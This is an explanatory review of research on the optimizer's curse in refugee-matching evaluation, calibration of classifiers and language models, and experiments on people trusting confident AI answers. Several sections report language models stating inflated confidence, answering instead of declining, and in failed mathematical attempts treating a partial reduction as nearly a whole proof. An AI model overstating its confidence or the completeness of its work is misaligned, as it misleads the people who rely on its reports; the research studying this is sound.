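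The 96% doesn't describe research on decisions in general, because the sample covers one journal and the search looked for papers whose abstracts present a gain as a main result. It measures how many papers are vulnerable to the problem, not how many of their gains are false.

Many of the papers gave no defence of the method. Bastani and colleagues sort the defences they found into four:

- The model is accurate, stable and well calibrated.
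- The past assignments were random.
- The type of model is flexible enough to include the truth.
- Separate data produced the model that chose the policy and the model that judged it.

Two models of the same form can share errors that aren't due to chance, even when they are trained on different data, as two examples in the paper show. A good model trained on randomised data should have little bias, and a second model trained on other data shouldn't share the first one's chance errors, but these precautions together don't rule out the other shared errors.

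The first is about a model that is too simple. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose goes up to 99% of the maximum, then drops to 0 at the full dose. Researchers have unlimited records of patients on random doses and fit a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is only about 6 points, because it is far off only in the top 1% of doses. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks the full dose, where the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. Splitting the records doesn't help, because both halves give the same line.

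A more flexible model would avoid that mistake, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can make another. Suppose a refugee's income, relative to the average, is 10 times the value of some personal trait in either town, and almost everyone in the records went to town B. The model has one coefficient for the trait and another for the trait's extra effect in B, but the records are enough to estimate little more than their sum. Most flexible models use regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the estimates stable. Here the penalty splits the effect equally, 5 and 5. For a person whose trait is −1, the model correctly predicts −10 in town B but wrongly predicts −5 in town A. It therefore recommends A for everyone with a negative trait and predicts an average gain of about 2 per person, when the true gain is zero. A second model trained on separate data splits the effect in the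 same way, so it predicts the same false gain.

All four defences hold in this example. The model is accurate and calibrated on past cases because hardly any of them were in town A. Testing its predictions for town A alone would expose the error if enough people had gone there.

If Q̂(X, t) is the predicted outcome for person X in town t, Q(X, t) the true average outcome and π(X) the town that the new policy chooses, then with separate data for choosing and judging,

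$$\text{promised value} - \text{true value} = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(X, \pi(X)) - Q(X, \pi(X))\big].$$

The average is taken over the pairs of people and towns that the new policy creates, whereas accuracy and calibration checks use the pairs that the old policy created. This is also why the guarantee for calibrated models doesn't apply here. A doctor who acts on a patient's probability of illness doesn't change which patients the model has to assess, but a new allocation requires predictions for combinations that were rare or absent when the model was checked.

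Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee matching with 43 towns, 33,000 past refugees and 1,000 new ones. They modelled the simulation on the American data of Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), who first proposed the method. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a town score. Suppose two refugees score 60% and 20%, and two towns with one place each score 40% and 10%. Sending the stronger candidate to the better town gives chances of 50% and 15%, and swapping the two gives 35% and 30%. Both pairs add up to 65%, so with every place filled, no allocation can raise expected employment.

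When Bastani and colleagues used the 2018 paper's approach, the model-based method still showed gains of around 60%. That paper and one by Ahani and colleagues (2021) had claimed gains of 22% to 75% on real data. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, though they did worse than the first type under other settings. Retraining the judging model on resampled copies of the records, as Ahani and colleagues had done, removed most of the false gain for one type of model but left large false gains for the other two.

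Bastani and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the real allocations are useless. People and towns may well interact in reality, for example through language. The simulation shows that a reported gain of 60% is weak evidence of such an interaction, because the same method can report that gain when there is no interaction.

### Checking the gain without the model

Inverse probability weighting uses only outcomes that actually happened. It looks at the refugees whom the old process happened to send to the same town that the new plan picks for them. If Yᵢ is 1 when refugee i found work and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability with which the old process chose that town for her, the estimated employment rate under the new plan is

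$$\frac{\sum_{i \in M} Y_i / p_i}{\sum_{i \in M} 1 / p_i},$$

where M is the set of matching refugees. Someone in a town that received 2% of arrivals has a weight of 50, and someone in a town that received 10% has a weight of 10. The weights correct for the fact that the old process rarely produced matches in small towns. This works if the old assignments were random with known probabilities and the people choosing the plan hadn't used the outcomes that now test it.

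The drawback is that few refugees match. If 43 towns took equal shares of 1,000 refugees, only about 23 would have gone to the town assigned to them in the new plan. With an employment rate of 34%, a 95% interval based on 23 people extends about 19 percentage points either way, so a large gain or a complete failure could go undetected. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many refugees. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, when there is enough to make a model look good but too little to check the policy without relying on the model.

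Bastani and colleagues had sent their criticism to the matching researchers before publishing it. The reply is Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. It re-estimates the American gains with inverse probability weighting and with an augmented version, which starts from the model's predictions and uses the matching refugees to correct them. These are the main results for complete groups allocated at once, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

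| Data | Actual employment rate | Gain by the model alone | Gain by weighting | Gain by augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2018 paper | 33.7% | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| All 2016 assignments | 34.2% | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues tried ten variants, such as pooling small towns or placing refugees one at a time. The gain estimated by weighting alone was positive in all ten, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but four of the intervals included zero. The variants reuse much of the same data, so they are not ten separate confirmations.

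Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not produce the original gains. They suggest that regularisation may have made their models too cautious about differences between towns, so the true gains could be larger than predicted. Regularisation can create a false difference between towns, as in the two-town example, or shrink a real one. The reanalysis makes a true gain of zero less likely, but it can't establish how large the gain is. On the original data, the interval from weighting runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the model's estimate.

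A randomised trial gives better evidence about whether matching helps. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 refugee cases, each a family or a single person, placed in Switzerland between 2020 and 2023. A random draw decided whether the placement officer saw a canton recommended by the algorithm or one picked at random under the same quotas. Neither officers nor refugees knew which it was. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points from 22.3%, with an interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points. The team that developed the tool also ran the trial, but the blinding and official employment records leave little room for bias in the measurements.

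The 2018 paper had predicted that matching would raise employment in Switzerland from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 percentage points, or 73%. The closest figure from the trial is a gain of 4.6 points from 44.8%, or about 10%, in the third year after placement. The relative gains differ mostly because the starting rate was higher in the trial. In percentage points, the gain in the trial was a little under half of the predicted gain.

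The optimizer's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial can't show how much. Unlike the 2018 calculation, the algorithm in the trial had to keep nationalities evenly spread across cantons, place people as they arrived and work with fewer facts about them. The pandemic also changed the labour market after the first models had been trained. For refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, the algorithm's ranking of its preferred cantons had almost no relation to who found work, and the gain was indistinguishable from zero. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain was 3.9 points, compared with the 3.0 the model predicted for the placements actually made. The researchers had not planned to split the results by year, but the later results give no sign that the model overestimated the gain once conditions had settled.

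### Choosing a policy with its uncertainty in mind

Weighting can show that a policy's gain is too uncertain to trust, but it doesn't produce a better policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes taking the later check into account when choosing the policy. The method weighs the expected gain against the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. A policy with an expected gain of 6 points and a standard error of 4 has a z-score of 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2, while one with an expected gain of only 3 points and a standard error of 1 passes with a z-score of 3.

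The policy with the highest z-score stays close to the old one. It changes the probability of each action a little, and changes it most where the predicted benefit is large and the outcomes vary little. This keeps the weights small, so more of the test data counts, but the expected gain is smaller. Among the policies that offer the best available trade-offs, any further increase in expected gain lowers the z-score. The people in charge have to decide how much expected benefit to give up for better evidence. They also have to accept a policy that assigns some people partly by chance, which may be hard to explain to a refugee or a patient.

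The curse can build up in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take over several steps. Many methods estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action at the next step, so an overestimate at one step carries over to the step before. Suppose there are two steps, each with three worthless actions and errors like those in Smith and Winkler's example, and every first action leads to the same second step. The plan with the highest estimate then appears to be worth about 1.7 on average, twice the 0.85 for a single step. A program that has to learn from a fixed set of records can't try the actions to check its estimates.

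One remedy is to make the value estimates deliberately pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an early method of this kind, lowers the estimated values of actions that the records don't support. A simpler rule subtracts one standard error from each estimate. For the two options with estimates of 2.5 and 2.0 and standard errors of 2 and 0.5, this gives 0.5 and 1.5, which favors the second option, as the Bayesian correction does.

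Pessimism also penalises options that are good but unfamiliar. Suppose that, after the Bayesian correction, one option is worth 1.0 on average with a remaining standard deviation of 0.9, and another is worth 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.1 and 0.5, so the pessimist takes the second and gives up 0.4 on average. That may be acceptable to avoid a bad result in a single important decision. But a program that makes the same choice thousands of times gives up an expected 0.4 each time, and because it never tries the first option, it collects no data on what that option is worth.

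## Measurements of models: does stated confidence match results?

Researchers test whether a model is calibrated by comparing its confidence with its results on cases with known outcomes. Much of the early calibration work on deep neural networks used image classifiers. More recent work uses language models, which usually output a percentage when prompted for one.

### Image classifiers

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The older, 5-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The newer, 110-layer network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This surprised the researchers because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way choices. Calibration error grew when they made a network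 deeper or wider, and when they weakened the penalty on large weights. They say they can't claim that these changes cause the overconfidence.

A network can also be confident about inputs that resemble nothing it has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of network, whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the number it computes for each class is a linear function of the input. If one takes an input x and multiplies it by a larger and larger factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the number for class k is

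$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The leading class's margin over the others therefore grows roughly in proportion to α. With two classes, going five times as far out raises a confidence of 88% to about 99.995%. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same v_k in the region.

Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't solve this, because inputs further from the training data still reach the same confidence. For photographs, the theorem is only a warning, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be multiplied indefinitely. Not all classifiers have this flaw. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks based on the distance to training examples give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

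Smaller departures from the training data are more common in practice, such as when a hospital replaces its scanners. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under such shifts. Calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training set.

Guo and colleagues had linked overconfidence to size, but later measurements showed that language models, which are far larger than their networks, can be fairly well calibrated before they are fine-tuned into assistants. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models before and after this fine-tuning. They measured the probability each model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Before fine-tuning, expected calibration error was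 between 0.04 and 0.10, and in two of the three model families the larger model had the smaller error. The error was higher for all six models after fine-tuning.

### Asking for a percentage

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The first author wrote the questions by hand and kept them private, so that the models couldn't have met them in training. A quarter are puzzles about moving objects and a quarter are exact calculations. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest ask for facts that someone would have had to be present to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, the model gives one of four options and a probability from 0 to 100.

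Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%.

The benchmark ranks calibration by Brier score, but accuracy also affects that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, which is better, so it must have stated higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The paper also reports that this model, the most accurate, is not the best calibrated, but it bases this on a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, whose score is the same to three decimal places. The models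 that had reasonable accuracy but still scored worse than 0.1875 are better evidence that accuracy and calibration differ.

For comparison, one volunteer answered all the questions with internet access and a minute for each, and scored 0.105. One person can't represent people in general. The volunteer's results are also slightly inconsistent, since the accuracies for the four equal groups of questions average 66% but the paper gives 70.5% overall.

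Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

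The researchers also built a test in which they could change only the difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and predicts the age at death. It then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from American life tables. For the 1-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the correct figure was 9.6%.

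Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for every answer. On an easy test where it gets 95% right, it is underconfident by 15 points, and on a hard test where it gets 60% right, it is overconfident by 20 points. A model's measured overconfidence therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

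### The same model on easy and hard tasks

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six newer models as agents, which search through files with software tools before they answer. He wrote a set of fictional financial documents and 41 questions, each requiring facts from several documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection. Five of the models also took an easier quiz about reading charts.

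In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten texts about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. She chose texts in which the youngest writer sounds the most formal.

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on these tasks. The averages for the document questions combine the confidence bands that Sánchez reports and leave out a few answers that had no stated confidence.

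| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: confidence | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Whole collection | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |
| Matching texts to ages | 64% | 63% | 67% | 94% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost equally confident on the charts and the documents. Its confidence matched its accuracy on the charts, so it looked well calibrated there, but it was overconfident by about 16 points on the documents. Most of that gap was already there when the model had only the relevant documents, so having to find the evidence among other files was not the main reason. Fable 5 was close to calibrated with only the relevant documents, somewhat overconfident with the whole collection and underconfident on the charts.

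The document results contain an error that makes every model look worse. Sánchez's grading program rejects some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A version that accepts more forms changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right. Spread evenly, that would be about 3 percentage points per model, too little to explain a gap of 16. But a more thorough rescoring, which Sánchez calls provisional, had a larger effect. With the whole collection, it reduced the share of wrong answers that had a stated confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%. The overconfidence is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the test had 41 questions and an imperfect grader.

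Lee's study is even smaller, and its three texts are too few to show how well these models judge writers in general. DeepSeek V4 was very overconfident in it, stating 88% confidence on average but being right only 23% of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. But across four versions of the task, its confidence had practically no correlation with whether it was right, so it wouldn't have helped someone find the model's mistakes.

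### Useful for ordering, useless as a probability

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. On August 12, the model gave a probability of success for each one. Copies of it worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to published papers and tools for calculation.

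The researchers excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight had been solved before the model gave its probabilities. Three didn't state a clear true-or-false question. In the other two, the researchers' wording left out a condition, so the model answered the faulty version instead of the problem mathematicians care about. The model settled nine of the remaining 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Expected successes | Actual successes | Success rate |
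|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 22 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 12 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 12 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 7 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 54 | 9 | 10% |

The model's stated probabilities are far from accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating the actual success rate of 10.3% would have scored about 0.093. Almost all the excess error comes from the model's average confidence being too high. Stating that average, 61.7%, for every problem would have scored about 0.356, so varying the estimates between problems hardly improved the score.

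Those differences still help in choosing which problems to try, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, four succeeded, compared with five of the other 70. Dividing every stated chance by six would lower the Brier score to about 0.09 without changing the order of the problems, but nobody could have known to divide by six before seeing the results.

The ranking ability is less certain than it looks because it depends on only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of about 0.52 to 0.91. Even this interval assumes that the problems are independent, but one argument settled two of the nine and another settled three.

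The model kept only problems to which it gave at least a 50% chance, so the study can't show whether a stated 10% would have been accurate. The optimizer's curse also applies to this selection, so the model may be less overconfident about mathematical problems in general. But the model chose the problems itself, and a calibrated model would have settled about 54 of those it picked.

Checking the successes is difficult too. A computer program has verified the proofs of all nine, but the program lacks some of the geometry involved, so several proofs assume a few geometric facts. The researchers report that in the failures, the model often reduced a conjecture to a smaller problem and treated that as nearly the whole proof. It reduced the conjecture at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

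### Higher confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six models a question and one of its four options, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how confident the model was in that option. They did this with all four options, so both versions covered the same right and wrong answers.

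The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The percentages they stated were 18 points higher on average, and their ratings on a scale from "very low" to "very high" were 27 points higher when converted to numbers. When the models were asked whether the answer was true, the probability they assigned to "true" was 16 points higher. The effect varied a lot between models, and the stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B.

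Calibration was better on average when the answer was presented as the user's. Anything that lowered confidence would have produced some of that improvement, because the models' confidence was too high and only one option in four is right. Still, the comparison shows that part of the confidence comes from the format of the conversation. A chatbot may report higher confidence in its last answer than in the same answer pasted into a new conversation as the user's own.

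### How training could produce overconfidence

Guo and colleagues offer an explanation based on the loss that training usually minimises. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the loss is −log p, which is 0.105 at 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Because the loss never quite reaches zero, a network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower it by becoming more confident.

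That confidence is justified on the training images, where the network is nearly always right, but the network stays confident on new images, where it is wrong more often. Suppose a network is right on 73% of new cases with two possible labels. Its average loss is 0.58 if it always gives its chosen label a probability of 73%, and 1.25 if it always gives 99%. In the later stages of training, Guo and colleagues' network made fewer errors on new images, down from 29% to 27%, but its loss on those images rose because its probabilities became less accurate.

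The same loss can also produce good calibration, because the true probabilities minimise it on average over new cases. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this fact in *Know When You're Wrong* to explain why language models that learn from examples tend to be calibrated. The two accounts are compatible, because a network that has nearly memorised its labels is right on almost every training example, so more confidence lowers its loss, whereas one that can't memorise its data minimises the loss by matching the frequencies in them.

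Xie and colleagues argue that reward-based training removes this pressure towards the true frequencies. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model gives A with probability p. Learning from recorded answers minimises

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 60%. If each right answer instead earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

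$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p,$$

which is highest at p = 100%. The model that earns the most always answers A, and the probability it gives to A no longer shows how often A is right. Common methods limit how far the model can change in one step, but repeated steps keep pushing in the same direction.

Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that its developer had already trained with rewards. Its expected calibration error averaged 0.163 over seven tasks. Further training on example answers lowered this to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Further training with rewards, or with pairs of better and worse answers, made the model's confidence less reliable. The training examples covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the results don't show whether the improvement would extend to other kinds of questions.

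*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found better calibration after training on examples than after training with rewards, although the rewards led to about 3% higher accuracy. The models trained with rewards were about as overconfident as the model they started from, which is weaker evidence that rewards harm calibration than a rise in overconfidence would have been.

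The before-and-after comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues covers more models. Fine-tuning raised average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19, and putting the questions in chat format raised it to 0.22. This is good evidence that something in fine-tuning harms calibration, but it doesn't show whether rewards are the cause, because developers usually combine training on rewards with training on examples.

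Rewards could also affect how a model expresses confidence. Developers often train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that such reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. This would explain inflated percentages more directly than the argument about A and B, which concerns the probability that a model gives an answer, not the confidence it states when asked. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small group of components inside models that raise these stated percentages. Adjusting a few of them while the model was running improved calibration considerably. This helps to locate the overconfidence but doesn't explain how training produced it.

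Another explanation is the way tests are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training teaches models to answer, even wrongly, rather than say "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses gets a higher score than one that sometimes declines. If tests deducted c points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

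The arithmetic is sound, and models do behave as it predicts. None of the six models in Sánchez's audit declined a question, though he offered no credit for declining. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to guess the writers' ages in 15 sessions, while the older GPT-4o never refused. Lee thinks this is consistent with a deliberate change in training. The argument explains why a model answers when it doesn't know, but it does less to explain why the model calls that answer 98% certain, since a test that counts only right answers gives the same score whatever confidence the model states.

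### Larger models, more reasoning and underconfidence

Larger models' stated confidence often matches their results better. In every family that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the larger model had a better Brier score than the smaller one of the same generation. Xie and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3 and found a calibration error of 0.116 for the larger and 0.163 for the smaller. But larger models also get more questions right, which can improve both measures by itself. If two models state 95% on everything, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, the second has a much smaller calibration error, even though neither model's confidence varies with the difficulty of the question.

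The life expectancy test avoids most of this problem because nobody can predict an individual's death very accurately. Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six models that do so less. The reasoning models were 54.2% accurate and stated 53.5% confidence on average, while the others were 52.8% accurate and stated 66.5%. Calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. Since the two groups were about equally accurate, the better calibration can't be a by-product of higher accuracy. It may not come from reasoning alone, though, because the groups also differ in other ways, including size.

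OpenAI's GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison, because users can change how much reasoning the same model does. On ConfidenceBench, its Brier score was 0.141 with the low setting, 0.117 with the standard one and 0.121 with the high one. Some additional reasoning helped, but the highest setting did not help further. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark's finding that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

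Other models are underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. On questions nobody could know the answer to, the best models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, perhaps because some options were easier to rule out than the author intended. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable in most uses, but it leads to unnecessary spending where someone pays to check every low-confidence answer. In Lee's study, a rule that sent every answer with stated confidence below 80% to an expert would have sent most of Fable 5's answers, 94% of which were right, and let through most of DeepSeek V4's, 77% of which were wrong.

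In all these tests, researchers asked for a probability or read it from the model, then compared it with an answer key. Nobody had to act on the results. A mathematician with the list of 87 conjectures could probably save some time by using the stated chances to decide which to try first. She could also take them literally and promise a funder 54 theorems. Calibration error and AUROC would be the same in both cases, so only an experiment with people could show which she would do.

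## Experiments on why people trust outputs that state no doubt

Several recent experiments test what people do with an answer when nothing on the screen shows how reliable it is. In some, the researchers knew the answers were wrong.

### An answer in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also ask an AI model. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered the questions wrong.

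In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the replication used wrong answers recorded in advance. In the replication, people declined 44% of the questions without these answers and 3% with them.

The other three experiments also varied whether participants were paid for accuracy. Half earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, participants saw the advice on the screen without asking for it.

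| Experiment | Payment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (advice shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (advice shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

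The advice led people to give wrong answers even to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the third experiment without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Of that 34-point increase, 16 points came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer and 18 from questions they would have got right. Yet their average confidence in their answers rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

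Payment made people more careful. In the third experiment, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In the fourth, which reminded them of the payment before every question, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Paid participants also gave more right answers when the model was available. But they still declined to answer far too rarely. With these payments, answering was worthwhile only above a 50% chance of being right. In the third experiment, paid participants lost an average of about 6 cents per question with the model and about 1 cent without it, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

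This design cannot measure how often people are misled on ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the vehicle but were often right on the others. Someone who usually gets good answers from such systems has some reason to expect another one. Still, the participants' high confidence shows that most of them saw no warning signs in these wrong answers.

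### Guessing how sure the machine is

When people see no statement of confidence, they may infer how confident the source was. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied this in seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched a player decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then guessed how confident the player had been, from 0 to 100. The researchers described the player as another person in some rounds and as a robot in others, but generated the behaviour of both from the same records of human players.

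Participants guessed higher confidence when the answer came quickly. When the answer was right, they also guessed higher confidence if the pattern was easy to see. These cues make sense for judging people, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but they are less informative about a program, whose speed may depend mostly on its hardware. Schmerl's *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* reports on research suggesting that people who want advice on something complex may prefer a slower system.

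Participants also rated the robot as more confident than the person, at 54 versus 46 on average, although the two performed identically. The gap was 12 points when both answered at machine-like speed, and 9 when the researchers showed no picture and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It was 4 points on questions about which of two countries has more people. There was no overall gap when the task was to name the emotion on a face, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be better at that.

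Another experiment tested the effect of reputation directly. Participants first watched two algorithms and saw whether each answer was right. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the second phase, both were right 65% of the time, but participants no longer saw the results. They still rated the previously more accurate algorithm as more confident, at 59 compared with 55. The difference is small, and the ratings were reasonable because participants couldn't have known that the algorithms had changed. Hospital staff could be in the same position if a model did well in its first months and then became less accurate, and nobody showed them the results.

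These impressions may affect decisions. In a further experiment, participants chose an image, saw the choice of an adviser that was as accurate as a human player, and could then change their minds. When the adviser disagreed, they switched in 30% of cases overall, and the odds of switching were about four times as high for an algorithm as for a person. But Colombatto and Fleming didn't ask these participants how confident the adviser seemed, so they may have switched more often for an algorithm because they thought it would be more accurate, rather than because it seemed more confident.

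### Following an assistant that is sometimes wrong

In the film experiments the advice was almost never right, so they couldn't test whether people follow good advice more often than bad. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, offered both kinds of advice on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. It added a short explanation to right and wrong answers alike.

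The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no assistant. Those who had one opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some people would have made the same tempting mistake on their own. Accuracy over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat, measures the harm better. It was 46% without an assistant, 71% when the assistant was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

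On average, the assistant helped a little. It was wrong about half the time, so people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those who didn't. If people had treated a less accurate assistant the same way, one that was right 36% of the time would have left them no more or less accurate than having no assistant. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65 to 77 out of 100, and it didn't fall reliably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the assistant.

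Shaw and Nave call uncritical adoption of an assistant's answers "cognitive surrender". They expected time pressure to encourage it. In their second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy without the assistant from 47% to 33%, but it didn't make people follow the assistant's wrong answers more often. Among those who opened the chat, 72% followed a wrong answer with the limit and 75% without it.

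The effect was larger in the third experiment, which had 450 people. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chat, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Since payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

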